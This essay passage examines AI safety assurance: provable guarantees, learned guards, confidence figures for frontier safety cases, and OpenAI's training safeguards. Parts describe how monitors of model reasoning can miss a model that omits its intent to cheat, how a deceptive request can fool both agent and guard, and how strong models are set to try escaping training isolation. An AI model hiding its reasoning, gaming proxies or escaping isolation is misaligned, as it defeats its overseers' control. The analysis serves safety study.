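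This makes the guarantee sound but can make the system useless. Suppose the world model allows people to react to the invoice agent's emails in any way. Someone could then respond to a polite reminder by sending the money to a stranger, so the verifier has to reject the reminder. For the agent to do its work, someone has to restrict the allowed reactions, and each restriction relies on an assumption about people that may be false.

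Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. It would not show that people could understand and audit such a model, though, and they accept that accuracy and readability may conflict in models of human behaviour. They reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. No approach avoids assumptions, but some need far fewer. Guaranteeing the daily payment limit requires assumptions about how the company's bank connection works, which are far fewer than the assumptions about readers needed to guarantee that "no reader comes to harm".

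Another objection is that nobody can formalise the harms that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may stop tracking it once an AI system optimises for the substitute. For example, if the invoice agent had to minimise complaints from suppliers, it could do so by paying every bill.

The paper suggests several ways to deal with the difficulty of writing specifications. Engineers can specify a whole system when they cannot specify a part, for example by setting the distance a car must keep from every object. They can choose a condition stricter than safety requires, or use several specifications at once. AI systems can suggest specifications and find cases in which two candidates disagree. The paper adds that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should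 do, so they share this difficulty. That is a fair reply to advocates of other ways of training a model, but a weaker one to someone who only wants a payment limit. Such a limit works without a definition of harm, but it prevents only the harm that the company anticipated.

Dickson also stresses that a proof about software leaves much out. The guarantee for NASA's Perseverance lander covered the onboard program, not the landing on Mars, and a defective transistor could still have made the program fail. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have defeated formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. They propose verifying the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory devices and building larger systems from them.

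The post relies more on models that leave out most of the physics. For example, the makers of a table-tennis robot modelled the soft rubber of the bat as three extra springs, and this was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. The author concedes that the approximation has no certified error bound, so it is evidence that such models can be useful, but not yet that their accuracy can be guaranteed. A monitor could compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer controller when they diverge. The author expects AI to make such modelling much less work, but accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how soon.

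Dickson would find the claims more reasonable if they were about rough estimates of failure rates. The post calls this a false choice, because a proof can establish that a probability is at most 1% without claiming that it is zero. It also responds to the complaint that guarantees would last only a short time, arguing that a short time can be enough if a simple backup controller can always recover. The verifier then only has to show that the next few steps leave the system recoverable. This approach suits a machine that can slow down or return to a safe position, but it is less suited to the invoice agent, which can't take back an email it has sent.

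### Guarding the model

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to guard a learned component with simpler ones. This preference belongs to what they call the dependability perspective, which holds that high confidence in a critical component requires a nearly complete understanding of it. People who take the trustworthiness perspective instead seek assurance about the AI model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby regard guaranteed safety as speculative.

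The two camps are closer on narrow tasks than this suggests. The early applications that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log in to without the correct credentials. A dependability engineer would call these guards. The camps disagree about how much of the world a guard can cover. In the invoice agent example, the company could build the permission checker now, but a sound model of how its suppliers react to emails would still require research.

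A guard against harmful emails has the same difficulty as a guard against collisions, which needs learned perception. It has to understand the emails, which currently requires another language model. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such systems need both perspectives, because someone has to establish how far to trust the guard's learned part. They suggest reducing that trust by using diverse components and several layers of defence, and by dividing the operating conditions into small pieces in which perception is easier to assure.

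Multiplying a main system's failure rate by the probability that its guard is imperfect doesn't help when the guard is learned, because a learned guard is almost certainly imperfect. Engineers must instead rely on measured failure rates for the two components, which may fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 emails an agent writes is harmful, and that the guard misses 1% of harmful emails in general. If the two fail independently, one in 100,000 of the agent's emails is harmful and gets through. But a cleverly worded request that misleads the agent may also mislead the guard. If the guard misses half of the harmful emails that this agent actually writes, the rate is one in 2,000.

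OpenAI already uses learned guards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

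A specification for such a monitor includes an unusual assumption about how the guarded model reasons. OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Retraining the guarded model can therefore raise the monitor's failure rate, even if the monitor is unchanged. A payment limit does not depend on the model's reasoning in this way. A company can rely less on the learned guard by giving ordinary software every check it can perform, such as comparing account numbers with a list, and leaving the language model only the questions that require reading.

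### Confidence in a frontier AI safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies Assurance 2.0 to an existing safety case template. The top-level claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The template uses an inability argument, which is meant to show that the system cannot cause the harm even without safeguards.

Some of the supporting claims concern people and procedures and closely resemble component specifications. One is that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day, and another is that the developer takes the system offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. A tester could check each deadline, but serious doubts would remain about both claims. Attackers sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone notices, so a record of detected attacks cannot show what fraction the monitoring missed.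 An emergency drill may go well even if executives would hesitate to shut down a profitable product in a real emergency.

The researchers calculated how confident they would have to be in each part of a small fragment of the case, with seven components, to be 95% confident in the fragment's main claim. They used two methods. One multiplies the confidences, and the other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%. Both gave the same answer:

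0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993 and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.993

So each component needs 99.3%. In a case with 70 components, each would need about 99.93%. The researchers think even 99.3% would be very hard to justify for claims that involve judgements about the future. They caution that their fragment needs every claim to be true, and say that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the problem.

To obtain probabilities for individual claims, they tried replacing a panel of experts with 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each instance was given a role, such as economist or policy analyst, and estimated a probability. The instances then saw a summary of the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the panel tended to disagree more about the questions it got wrong, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

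The method improves on asking one engineer for a number because its estimates are easier to reproduce. But 50 instances of one model share the same training and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The researchers call the approach experimental.

Like other confidence figures, these can help a team decide where to work next but cannot be used as a rate of harm. They also show how far a plausible argument may fall short of the confidence needed when the potential harm is severe. The researchers suggest that a developer could include the rate in the claim and argue that the probability of misuse costing more than a stated sum is at most a stated percentage. Such a claim could be used in a harm budget, although the evidence for it would be no easier to find.

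### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases in terms of deployment. But an AI agent that uses tools during training can do damage before it is deployed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, therefore calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

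*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, lists many of the recommended safeguards. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, adds details of the alerts and approvals. Several of these safeguards could become component specifications. The wording and figures in the middle column are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Possible specification | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
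| Training pauses if nobody answers a priority alert in time | If 30 minutes pass without an answer, the run stops within one minute | Whether the monitor raises the alert |
| Write-once storage holds the agents' transcripts | Storage receives a record of every action before the action takes effect, and no record ever changes | Whether every action passes through the recorder |
| Automated graders cannot see the model's reasoning | The grader's input has no field for reasoning | Whether the final answer repeats the reasoning |
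| Senior leaders review each safety case, and any of them can veto the run | No run starts without every signature | Whether the argument is sound |
| Monitoring has high recall | The monitor flags at least 99% of misaligned actions, with 95% confidence | Which actions count, and how to sample them |

The first four need little or no statistics, and engineers could prove much of what they require. The last is a probabilistic contract. Testers could estimate the monitor's recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, but they have no samples of unknown kinds.

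Writing out the deadlines also makes it possible to add them up. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security. Its teams then had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false or else pause the activity. If the second period begins when the first ends, an agent could continue for an hour. At one action every ten seconds, it could take 360 actions, and its isolation has to withstand all of them.

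In a later account of its safeguards, OpenAI adds that training should take place without live internet access. It tests this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. These tests are good evidence about the isolation contract, since those models are the most likely to find a gap. They do not give a failure probability, because the attempts are not a random sample and a stronger model may later succeed where these failed.

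thezvi considers OpenAI's full list a good set of aspirations but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A list of safeguards becomes a case only when someone sets a tolerable rate of harm and explains why the safeguards together would keep to it.

The claims about the model itself are harder still. In a later post, thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an agreement under which the evaluation organisation Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models:

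- Training did not give them an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The third claim concerns a finite set of records, so assessors can check it once they have defined what counts as an attempt. thezvi would count attempts that a safeguard blocked or that the model abandoned. The first claim is about the causes of a model's behaviour, and assessors have no interface at which to test it.

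The fourth claim has the same problem as the laser sensor's snow mode. If the models have never attempted subversion, the records contain no attempts that the monitor could have missed, so they are equally consistent with a monitor that would catch every attempt and one that would catch none. To estimate the detection rate, assessors need examples of subversion. They could train models to attempt it, but would then have to argue that these models reason as openly as a model that came to misbehave without such training.
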